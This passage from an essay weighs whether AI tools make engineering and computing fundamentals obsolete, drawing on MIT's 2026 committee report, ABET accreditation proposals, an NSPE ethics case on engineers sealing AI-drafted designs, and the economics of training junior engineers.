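In *Fall 2026 Recommendations for AI in Higher Education*, Fonseca quotes a broader claim by Daniel Lemire, a computer science professor in Quebec, that "the conventional university degree is obsolete." Lemire's reason is that AI tools can prove hard theorems, write thousands of lines of code in seconds and produce something close to a doctoral thesis in less than an hour. He also expects most universities to fail badly because their committees cannot change courses quickly enough.

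Lemire is right that AI tools can do the exercises. An MIT committee on AI in teaching found that AI can give credible answers to almost any written assignment in the university's undergraduate courses (MIT, 2026). But teachers assign a beam problem to build the student's ability, and a tool that solves it does not change what the student can do. If people found a faster or cheaper way to learn the material, the degree could become obsolete while the knowledge remained useful.

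The case for dropping a subject is stronger when people no longer need to check the tool that replaced it. Few programmers read the machine code their compilers produce, because compilers rarely get it wrong. In Lijo's model, checking stops being worthwhile sooner when undetected errors do little harm, so the knowledge needed to check a personal website could become obsolete long before the knowledge needed to check a retaining wall.

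### The view that fundamentals matter more

MacLeod (2007) argued in *Structural engineering competence in the computer era* that computers require more intellectual effort and competence from engineers than older methods did. Engineers can use programs to analyse structures that nobody would have attempted by hand, but they then have to judge results that are harder to anticipate.

Programs have also become easier to operate. *The importance of understanding computer analyses in civil engineering* (Borthwick, Carpenter and colleagues, 2013) warns that graphical interfaces give more people the confidence to run a model, including people who lack an expert's understanding of its physics. The same concern applies to AI tools, which accept requests in ordinary English.

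One example is a hypothetical sewage spill into Cardiff Bay in Wales. The engineer wants to know how polluted the water will be 12 hours later, which depends on how quickly the bacteria die. Most commercial models use a constant death rate. Measurements in the bay showed that the rate depends on sunlight, among other things, and that almost no bacteria die at night. A model with separate day and night rates gives very different results for spills at 4 p.m. and 4 a.m., while a model with a constant rate gives the same result for both.

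An engineer who knows that sunlight kills bacteria would question a model in which the time of the spill made no difference. Someone without this knowledge could confirm that the program had solved every equation correctly and still accept a wrong answer. Borthwick and colleagues add that undergraduate courses leave out some of the science behind widely used environmental models, so students may need to learn more fundamentals than they do now.

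The most serious example Borthwick and colleagues give is the 2004 collapse of an excavation beside the Nicoll Highway in Singapore, which killed four workers. They report that an international panel found that the engineer responsible for the analysis had not understood the software, the mathematical model of the soil or the local ground conditions. This case is better evidence than Sleipner A that a lack of knowledge can be dangerous, because Sleipner's designers were experts who did not use what they knew.

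Knowledge is not always enough to catch errors, however. In another of their examples, an inexperienced user processed the results of a flood model incorrectly and produced a map that greatly exaggerated the flooding on one side of a river. Other people checked the map but missed the error at first because the area had no record of past floods to compare it with. Better-educated checkers would also have lacked such a record, though they might have been more suspicious of how the user combined the water levels of the river and its tributaries.

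### The view that engineers need different fundamentals

Alcides Fonseca, who teaches computer science in Lisbon, expects the skills software developers need to change rather than disappear. He thinks the latest AI models, together with the software that runs and tests their work, produce better programs than the average human team. He predicts two kinds of developer. Product engineers will work out what a program should do, have AI write it and make sure it meets the requirements. Infrastructure and research engineers will build the underlying tools, such as networks and AI models, and will need deeper technical knowledge.

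Fonseca's list of what to teach is surprisingly traditional. It includes the foundations of programming, databases, distributed systems and security, along with newer subjects such as AI models and how to evaluate them. He wants students to learn software architecture so that they can criticise what AI agents produce. He also recommends specification languages, which let a programmer state precisely what a program must do. His list would replace some courses, but students would still learn foundational skills.

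He describes this as a personal opinion, and his evidence comes mainly from his own classes. He has been giving more perfect marks than ever and also more marks below 4 out of 20. He believes AI helps motivated students and lets others avoid learning, which could explain the pattern, but so could changes in his exams or his students.

Teaching specification and testing in place of domain knowledge may also be harder than it sounds. The programmer who misunderstood the load on the gym floor could have written a clear specification, but it would still have left out the weight of the slab. Similarly, a student can learn to round numbers quickly, but needs to know some mechanics to decide which quantity to estimate.

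### What universities and accreditors proposed in 2026

An MIT committee that included staff and students asked instructors to reconsider what each course should teach. It asked whether most students need to be able to write complex programs by hand, but left the answer to instructors and departments. The committee did not want a single rule for everyone, because a first-year student is still building foundational skills, while a doctoral student may use AI to read faster in a field they already know well.

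The committee also recommended oral exams, portfolios, and assignments that students complete at home and then discuss in class. These would make it harder for students to pass without understanding their work. It advised against simply giving more weight to timed exams, because students would then have less reason to work through long problems. It also wanted students to learn how to specify a problem for an AI tool, how to verify the output, and when not to use AI.

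AI can also allow more ambitious teaching. In MIT's advanced software engineering course, students can now build programs of nearly commercial quality in one term and study how different designs perform in realistic conditions. Students in such a course could learn a lot about designing and testing systems while writing little code themselves.

The committee worked for five months and relied largely on surveys, meetings and people's impressions, so its report is better evidence of what teachers and students worry about than of how much students learn. In one survey it cited, 90 percent of undergraduates were concerned about relying too much on language models. Its recommendations are not yet rules. MIT's *AI use policy and resources for instructors* (2026) confirmed that the university had no general requirements for course policies on AI that autumn.

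Universities disagree about how much students should use AI. The Straits Times' *An MIT report warns AI is causing ‘cognitive surrender’* (2026) reported that Ohio State University requires students in every subject to become fluent in AI, while some other universities ban or strictly limit its use. Engineering teachers at the University of Arkansas began a pilot project to find out how students should use AI tools, according to University of Arkansas News' *Engineering Faculty Put AI to the Test in the Classroom* (2026).

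Accreditation changes more slowly. The *2026-2027 Criteria for Accrediting Engineering Programs* from ABET, an American organisation that accredits engineering and computing degrees, include a proposed revision of the general curriculum rules for engineering degrees. The proposal would require at least 30 credit hours of mathematics and basic science and 45 of engineering topics, which together make up more than 60 percent of a typical 120-hour American degree. It requires "modern engineering tools" but does not mention AI. If ABET adopts it, reviewers will first apply it in 2027–28.

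ABET's criteria require software engineering degrees to cover requirements analysis, verification and validation, computing fundamentals, and discrete mathematics. Much of what Fonseca and MIT's committee recommend is therefore already part of the subject, though it may deserve more time.

ABET is also considering a proposal to make every accredited computing degree cover the responsible use of AI. CSAB, which works with ABET on computing criteria, reported on the proposal in July 2026. ABET will not make a final decision before autumn 2027. CSAB also described new criteria for degrees in AI and machine learning, which were due for a final vote on 6 November 2026 and would take effect in autumn 2027.

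These proposals would all keep the fundamentals but would not guarantee that students learn them. Credit hours measure how much a university teaches, so a student who hands every assignment to an AI tool can take 45 credit hours of engineering and learn much less than the transcript suggests. In its general statement on AI, ABET mentions preserving foundational knowledge but leaves each university to decide how students use the technology.

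### What an engineer's signature certifies

Professional rules show most clearly what society expects of engineers who check designs. In the United States, state boards license engineers, usually after a degree, several years of experience and two exams. Under the code of ethics of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), engineers may sign a document only if they are competent in its subject and it was prepared under their direction and control. The signature identifies a person who had the knowledge to judge the design and took responsibility for it, though it does not guarantee that the design is correct.

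NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* (Case 24-02) applies this code to AI. The society's ethics board considered an experienced environmental engineer whose mentor had reviewed the engineer's reports until retiring. The engineer used AI to draft a report on a groundwater contaminant and to prepare designs for changing the site's groundwater infrastructure.

The engineer checked the report thoroughly against journal articles but gave the designs only a quick review. The client then found that dimensions in the designs did not line up and that safety features required by local regulations were missing.

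The board did not object to AI as such, and compared an AI tool to an intern, whose suggestions an engineer should question and understand before accepting them. It criticised the report because the engineer had uploaded the client's private information without permission and left out necessary citations. It also found that the engineer had failed to keep "responsible charge" of the designs before sealing them. The engineer had no general duty to tell the client about the AI, though the board recommended considering disclosure when AI plays a large part.

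NSPE defines responsible charge as active involvement from conception to completion, and an engineer who only reviews finished drawings does not meet that standard. This conflicts with the idea that engineers will become checkers. An engineer could find every error in a design that AI produced alone and still break the rule, because it requires taking part in the decisions. Taking part matters in practice because someone who chose the layout of a structure knows which alternatives they rejected and why, while a reviewer has to reconstruct that reasoning from the finished drawings.

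The board assumed the engineer was competent. The case describes "strong technical expertise," and the board blamed the errors on inadequate oversight. It contrasted the case with one from 1998, in which an engineer with no facilities design experience began offering such designs with the help of a CD-ROM. The board had ruled this unethical even though the software was meant to make experience unnecessary. It reached both decisions without needing to test how well an engineer could find errors in the software's work.

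Other bodies take similar positions. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors considers AI software a tool and notes that the state's engineering laws do not directly ban it. NSPE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) proposes that people who design, develop or oversee AI systems that directly affect public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers. That would affect many software developers, most of whom do not need a licence.

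The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets duties for high-risk systems, such as AI used as a safety component in supplying water or electricity. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them and stay aware of automation bias. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not require these people to pass an exam or catch a minimum share of errors. An ordinary program for designing floors would probably not count as high-risk.

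All these rules depend on engineers being competent, but they do little to establish whether a particular engineer is. A licensing exam comes closest, because it tests knowledge of the field directly. But an engineer may take it decades before reviewing an AI-written design, and can still have a valid licence after forgetting how to design a slab by hand. The exam also does not measure how many errors they would catch when busy.

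### Whether engineers need the skill, how they learn it and who pays

People who argue about obsolescence often answer different questions: whether anyone needs foundational skill to check the work, whether students can gain it only by doing the work by hand, and whether employers will pay for people to learn it. A person can consistently believe that engineers need the skill, that they can learn it with software, and that employers will not pay for them to learn it.

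The need for foundational skill depends on the task and on who else is available. A firm with good automated tests may need only a few people who have it. But NSPE's code of ethics requires anyone who signs engineering documents to be competent in the subject, no matter how good the firm's software is.

Hand calculation combines several activities, and students may not need all of them. A student who solves the three-support beam by hand has to decide how it bends, set up the equations and do the arithmetic. Another student could predict the direction of the force at C, run the software and explain any difference between the prediction and the result. The second student skips most of the arithmetic but still has to think about how the beam behaves, which is the more important part to learn if MacLeod is right.

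The experiments on AI and learning are consistent with this but do not prove it. In the Trio experiment, people who wrote their own code and asked the AI only about concepts did better than people who had it write everything, but participants had chosen how to use it. Hanson's students could check software without knowing its methods, but their earlier mechanics courses presumably involved a lot of hand calculation.

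Junior engineers used to offset part of the cost of their training by doing routine work. If AI can do that work more cheaply, a firm may lose money by training them. In an invented example, a trainee costs a firm $80,000 a year for three years, or $240,000 in total. Once trained, the engineer earns the firm $40,000 a year more than their salary for five years, or $200,000 in total, if they stay.

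| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the trainee's work each year | $75,000 | $50,000 |
| Cost of three years' training, after subtracting that value | $15,000 | $90,000 |
| Chance of staying at which the firm breaks even | 7.5% | 45% |

If 40 percent of trainees stay, training is very profitable for the firm before AI and loses money afterwards. The training is still worth more than it costs overall, because engineers who leave are just as useful elsewhere, but much of the benefit goes to them or to other firms. Each firm may then prefer to hire people someone else has trained. Trainees could accept lower pay in return for training, or firms could share the cost, but neither will happen automatically.

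Fonseca says that companies are not hiring junior developers, though he gives no figures and does not show that AI is the reason. Similarly, MIT's committee heard that some instructors were considering using AI agents as research assistants in place of undergraduates. MIT's undergraduate research programme reaches 93 percent of its students, and the committee stressed that it exists to educate them, not to supply cheap labour. A university can choose to keep training students this way even when it is inefficient, but an engineering firm that competes on price may not be able to do the same for junior engineers. Yet engineers need several years of work experience before they can get a licence, and they rely on employers to provide it.
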